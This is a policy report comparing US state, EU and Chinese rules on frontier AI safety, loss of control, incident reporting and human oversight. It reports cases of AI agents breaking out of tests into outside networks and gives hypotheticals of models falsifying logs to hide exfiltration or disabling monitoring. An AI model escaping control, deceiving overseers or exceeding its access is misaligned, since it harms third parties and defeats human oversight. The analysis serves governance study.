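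Wiener said the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In a statement from the Office of Senator Wiener, he said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", and that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the bill's demands were modest and mostly amounted to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That description fits the law California passed next better than it fits SB 1047, which also prohibited unreasonable risks that a company's own policy might have allowed.

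### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts what to do instead. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also from Wiener, approvingly cites the principles of the resulting working group. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, drops its training-cost test and divides developers into two groups by revenue. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as large. They have further duties, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million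 per violation. A well-funded start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have to report incidents, but would face no civil penalty under the law for failing to do so.

A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about such capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, but a developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law. A company can change its framework at any time but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so weakening it could be embarrassing.

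Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Covering internal use is useful because developers can lose control of a model before releasing it.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect fewer people than SB 1047's would have. SB 1047 would have covered employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although others keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. The protection is still strong, because once an employee shows that a disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have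 dismissed the person anyway.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirements for developers and computing clusters, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and its annual audit. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover how it responds to critical incidents and how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company that includes a shutdown plan in its framework must follow it, but the framework doesn't have to include one.

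### Loss of control and deception under SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to plan for loss of control and to report it, but both duties have high thresholds. "Catastrophic risk" includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without defining it, and developers have to report it only if it causes death or bodily injury.

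The rule on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour are exempt. A developer could well have to report a model that, during ordinary programming work, falsified its activity logs to hide that it was copying data to an outside server. If the model instead openly ignored its instructions and deleted a customer's database, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because there was no deception and no injury.

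Whether a developer must report an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents depends on the wording of the law. Such an intrusion does not in itself injure anyone or cause a billion dollars of damage, so under SB 53 the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and whether the test was designed to elicit that deception. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more easily. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously "other than at the request of a user", or when technical controls failed critically, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It also covered the theft or escape of model weights on the same condition, whereas SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury.

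A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which is a long time if an agent is still active on someone else's network. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an original bill that required safety protocols before release, annual reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the bill set its threshold for coverage at $100 million in spending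 on computation and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue and lowered the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version had also required independent audits, but legislators dropped that requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show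 Your Work* (2026).

The final act therefore resembles SB 53, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it a close match with a few important differences. One is the deadline for disclosing incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A company that operates in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline, at least for incidents that both laws cover.

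New York's regulator also has more discretion than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules under it, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives and reviews reports. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that New York's Attorney General can also enforce some of the obligations. If frameworks prove too vague to be useful, the new office may be able to ask for more detail without a new law, though the extent of its powers will depend on the rules it writes.

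### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported. The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, though the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

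Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows SB 53 almost word for word, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts in Illinois. Illinois sets a shorter deadline for reports, 72 hours after a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

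From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement registers developers' ownership and contact details and involves no judgement of the model's safety. An earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois bill set the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day. The US Senate bill S. 2938 would fine a developer that refused federal testing $1 million a day.

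Starting on 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework and hire a third party each year to audit it. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may insist on security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies.

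The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them, and the quality of the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted version, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General access to the full text.

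The Illinois audits check whether a company does what it has promised, which reveals little about whether its models are safe. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. SB 1047 would have given auditors a harder and more useful job, because it would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and auditors to assess the steps they took to comply. But an auditor can judge with some confidence whether a company has kept its promises. There is no settled standard for when a frontier model is safe enough, so an audit under SB 1047 would have depended heavily on the auditor's own opinion.

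The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Even with a ban on payment by results, the auditor still wants to be hired again next year, a familiar weakness of financial audits. Two California measures of September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Enrolment makes it easier to exclude bad auditors. Developers would have a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier if certification protected them in court, so the quality of certification would depend heavily on how strictly the state supervised certifiers.

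The main terms of the four developer laws and bills are these:

| Law | Main coverage | Deadline for incident reports | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the model's training computation cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need over $500 million in revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | None | $1 million per violation |
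| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the state law's penalties. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the law treats as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue and a $3 million penalty is 0.6%. These sums are trivial for the largest developers, which are likely to care more about the publicity than the fine.

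### What the laws have changed so far

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to produce any filings, and the public can see few of them. Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. A low number of incidents could mean that little went wrong, that companies did not report what did, or that the incidents fell outside the law's definition, which mostly requires someone to be hurt.

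The frameworks are public, but it is difficult to tell whether the law changed what companies do. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, although not all gave consistent and sufficient information. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect. Better evidence would be a case where a company delayed a release or restricted a model only because its framework required it. However, companies have no duty to disclose whether their framework was the reason for such a decision, and a company that expects its framework to interfere with its plans can amend it first.

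The Illinois audits should reveal more, because an auditor has to describe where the company departed from its framework and why. Companies do not have to commission these audits until 2028.

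## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The US state laws mostly require developers to follow safety plans they write themselves. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a public authority can also order a company to make a model safer or take it off the market. The Act has two sets of rules for keeping AI under human control. Companies that build AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, must design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the dangers of the model itself, whatever its use. The rules for general-purpose models took effect first, although legislators added them late.

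### How a law about uses came to cover models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose. Software that ranked job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not. This scheme was poorly suited to a model that could rank applicants, write software and answer medical questions, and the problem became obvious when ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

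The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It added an article on "foundation models", meaning models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts in evaluating the models. They would also have had to build in an appropriate level of "corrigibility", roughly the ability of people to correct the model. The Parliament set no compute threshold, so a start-up with a modest foundation model would have had the same duties as the provider of GPT-4.

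The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, partly out of concern for European firms such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The deal of December 2023 put binding duties in the law at two levels. All providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and reduce their dangers. A code of practice would supply the details.

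### What the human overseer must be able to do

High-risk systems include those for recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the person overseeing it:

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
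- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene, or to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the case. The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

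Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are probably the most common settings for such systems.

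None of this binds companies yet. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for systems built into regulated products. Article 14 also covers a general-purpose model only if someone builds it into a high-risk system. Programming agents usually don't count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, even without the delay.

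### Whether overseers catch a machine's mistakes

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before the Act. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to events. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of those events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time, even though they had been trained to trust the gauges.

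Professionals have more experience and more at stake than students in a simulator, but they make similar errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A commercial product would presumably be wrong much less often, which is good for patients but could make the people overseeing it less alert.

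The Act addresses automation bias mainly through awareness, which seems to help only partly. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to miss problems the machine failed to report. Pairs of people did no better than individuals. The Act's two-person rule for biometric matches may work better, because it requires each person to check separately.

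Oversight is also harder when the AI is more capable than the person overseeing it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

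The mammography study and the flight simulations concerned advice on one case or event at a time, but an agent may act faster than anyone can read. Suppose an agent takes one action a second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. In an eight-hour shift, the agent takes 28,800 actions and the reviewer can judge 960. If those 960 are chosen at random, a single harmful action has about a 3% chance of being among them. A monitoring program could instead select the most suspicious 1%, or 288 actions, which the reviewer could judge in under two and a half hours. But the reviewer would depend on the program to flag the right ones, and the 1999 experiment suggests that people miss much of what a monitor fails to report.

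A person can oversee a fast AI agent only in a limited sense, by setting its permissions beforehand, responding to alarms and stopping it. Article 14 of the AI Act allows for this, because it requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks and autonomy and lets the provider build some of them into the system. A recital in the Act's non-binding explanatory text adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. These would be more effective than a stop button against a fast agent, because a person has to notice a problem before pressing the button.

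Regulators will find it hard to tell whether a company's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is "effective" or whether overseers recognise their own automation bias. One test would be to slip known errors into overseers' ordinary work and count how many they catch, but Article 14 doesn't require this. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works. That is too strong, since the most experienced radiologists still rated nearly half the images correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but a safeguard that fails about half the time is a poor last defence against a catastrophe.

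### The duties attached to the model

Articles 51 to 55 place duties on the developer instead of relying on an overseer. They apply to models with systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread "at scale across the value chain", and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

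The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

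A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* outlines how the provider can then argue that particular characteristics of its model make it safe. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and may do so after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The panel can raise an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The power to designate smaller models partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that small models may be dangerous too.

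Once a model is on the list, its provider has four further duties under Article 55. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. It must report serious incidents without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

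| | Article 14 | Articles 51 to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What triggers the rule | The system's intended use | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Main duty | Make it possible for people to oversee and stop the system | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep it secure |
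| Who enforces it | Mostly national authorities | The European Commission |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
| Enforceable from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2026 |

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

None of these articles mentions loss of control, and a recital refers only to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is much more specific. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which names four risks that a signatory must always assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

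The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists possible sources of loss of control, including a model deceiving people, replicating itself, resisting changes to its goals, and working autonomously to improve AI. Signatories must consider the model's capabilities, its propensities, and the tools and access it will have. These factors are similar to the three conditions in the International AI Safety Report 2026.

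A signatory must decide in advance what level of each risk is acceptable. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the company then identifies a risk, analyses it, compares it with the limit and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and repeats the process. For example, a company might rule out releasing any model that can disable its monitoring software without help. If staged tests showed that a new model could do so, the company would have to add safeguards and test again.

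The company records all this in two documents. The Framework sets out the company's general method and its limits. The Model Report explains how the company applied the method to a particular model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

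The company sets its own limits, which is also the main weakness of the US state laws. Unlike those laws, Article 55 separately requires the company to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can challenge a limit that is too lax.

The Code also gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach includes a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face counts as a breach fairly easily, without the questions about injury or deception that arise under California's SB 53.

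The European Commission keeps an updated list of signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A provider that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. Under Article 55, if it neither follows an approved code nor meets a European harmonised standard, it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

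### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) allows it to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum in New York and Illinois is $3 million. Companies don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

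The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

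At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall over specific incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on the companies' accounts of their models.

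The AI Office has few people for this work. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026) that the Commission should not spend its enforcement resources solely on cyberattacks and loss of control, but should also check whether companies have adequately considered fundamental rights. With so few staff, adding those checks would leave less time for the other risks.

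In October the AI Office turned to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Scientific Panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the office asked about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

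Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, though it could wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over accidents during tests. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that, although the rules do not apply during a test, they do apply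 once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent on another company's servers is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. The European Commission may have a stronger case under Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also not protect a company that was testing a model already on sale. The Commission takes the view in its *General FAQ* that a provider's duties can apply to a model used only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights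 of people in the EU.

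## China's framework against loss of control

China's main official text on keeping AI under human control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published on 9 September 2024 and updated to version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The framework is guidance, so no authority can fine a company for ignoring it. But it addresses loss of control more openly than the EU's AI Act, whose articles don't mention that risk. China's binding rules mostly cover other issues, chiefly what AI services tell the public.

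### Who wrote it and what force it has

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national body that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released both versions. The national internet emergency response centre drafted version 2.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to GMT8 Press' *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released* (2025). Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), published in a state-run newspaper, reports that research organisations and leading companies also took part. Some of the companies that should follow the document therefore had a say in it, as with the EU's Code of Practice.

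AGORA's database entry, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, lists the first version as "enacted" and as applying mainly to the private sector. The word "enacted" could mislead, because the framework is not a statute. It sets no penalties and gives no official the power to block a release.

Companies still have reasons to read the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a standards roadmap from the country's most influential AI standards body. Chinese national standards are either compulsory or recommended, but a regulator can make a recommended standard hard to avoid by using it to judge applications. A company that follows the framework now may have less to change when the standards are issued.

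### The risks and who should deal with them

The first version of the framework divides risks into two groups, according to TC260's English text, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Inherent risks, such as models that nobody can explain, poisoned training data or insecure chips and software, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from how people use it, and Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists four domains for them: the network, the real world, cognition and ethics.

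The framework lists loss of control under ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It says AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. Testers could stage situations to check for some of this, such as whether a model copies itself to another computer. But there is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system could escape its operators without being self-aware.

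The framework then gives separate advice to four groups:

- Developers should protect their training data, check for bias and test their models regularly, with a written plan and report.
- Service providers should explain what a product can and cannot do, monitor its risks, report safety incidents to the authorities, and reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse it.
- Users in important fields, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should not rely completely on AI for decisions, and should be able to switch quickly to people or older systems if it fails.
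- The general public should learn about the risks and avoid entering sensitive information.

The framework's most practical passage on human control advises important users to record when people reject the AI's decisions. These records could help show whether overseers are really checking the decisions. If a hospital's staff had rejected none of 10,000 recommendations, the hospital would have good reason to wonder whether they were checking them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require such records.

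The framework's advice covers the organisations that use AI more closely than the laboratories that build it. Its emergency controls are meant for systems in important fields, so they would not cover an experimental agent in a company's test environment. It also proposes that the government register systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability, but gives no number. Developers therefore can't tell whether their models would be covered, whereas they can with the American and European compute thresholds.

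### What changed in version 2.0

Version 2.0 keeps the structure of the first but classifies risks more finely and introduces principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The most relevant changes are these:

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Inherent and application risks | The same, plus wider effects on society and ethics that follow from use |
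| Grading | Calls for grading, with no method | Grades risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use |
| Loss of control | One of the ethical risks | Still a listed risk, and now part of a governing principle |

The new principle combines trustworthy use with the prevention of loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" because the main aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang also sees the framework as protecting humanity's long-term survival. The commentary appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's own website, so it is evidence of how the regulator wants people to read the document, not an independent assessment.

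Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also see growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models. The open-source issue is awkward for China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models.

The drafters had little earlier work to draw on when they wrote about loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It gives the ordinary word two senses: a machine fails to work according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that ignores an instruction is out of control in the first sense, but its operator can still switch it off. A binding rule would have to choose between these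 senses or set a threshold of severity, a problem that the US Senate's S. 2938 did not solve either.

### What Chinese law requires

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. These are instructions to the government and don't require developers, for example, to test whether their models resist shutdown. The law's general security duties still apply to companies that operate networks, with fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for violations with the most serious consequences. A company whose agent damaged critical infrastructure might be punished under those duties for poor network security, but not for losing control of the agent.

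The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 affect developers more directly. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The rules exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they probably would not cover agents that escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such agents either.

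A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, sets out what these services should test for. Its list of 31 risks includes subversion of the state, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of personal rights, but not loss of control.

Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, followed on 15 July 2026. They concern control in a narrower sense, mainly whether users can leave a product designed to keep them talking. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours, make it easy to leave, and have an employee take over if a user clearly threatened suicide. The last duty puts a person in charge at a critical moment, but the danger is to the user's health, and the system may be working as its developer intended.

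### Real concern or general language

Chinese officials and their advisers may have come to fear loss of control. The best evidence is the change between versions of the framework, since the drafters could have kept the subject at the end of a list. The warnings about self-replication are also evidence, because they don't help censors.

Similar worries appear in Chinese writing for domestic readers. Weng (翁, 2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, proposes using safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and backup systems to plan for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, so the paper shows that the subject can be discussed there, but not that the leadership agrees.

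The other reading is that the framework's language is general enough to serve whatever the state wants, especially controlling information and supporting industry. Sheehan and Singer themselves note the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content, which the framework also covers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and "controllable" technology has often meant technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* quotes the Cyberspace Administration promising a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, which could mean any of these things.

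The framework is also useful in diplomacy, because a government that wants more say in writing international rules benefits from having a safety framework to show, whether or not its own companies follow it. China Daily presented the framework as part of "a China solution to global AI governance". In November 2026, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

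The stronger evidence for the sceptical reading is that China already requires providers to meet detailed rules on content but leaves its advice on loss of control voluntary. Four months after version 2.0, CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that safety testing was becoming harder and that industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action. This suggests that companies had not found one in TC260's document.

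The two readings are compatible. The experts who drafted the framework may well be worried about losing control of AI, while regulators have so far focused enforcement on content, which they know how to check and have policed for decades. A compulsory standard requiring developers to test for self-replication or resistance to shutdown would be much better evidence of official concern than another statement of principle.

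### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, during trade talks in New York, they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both oversee economic policy, and neither runs a body that tests or regulates AI models.

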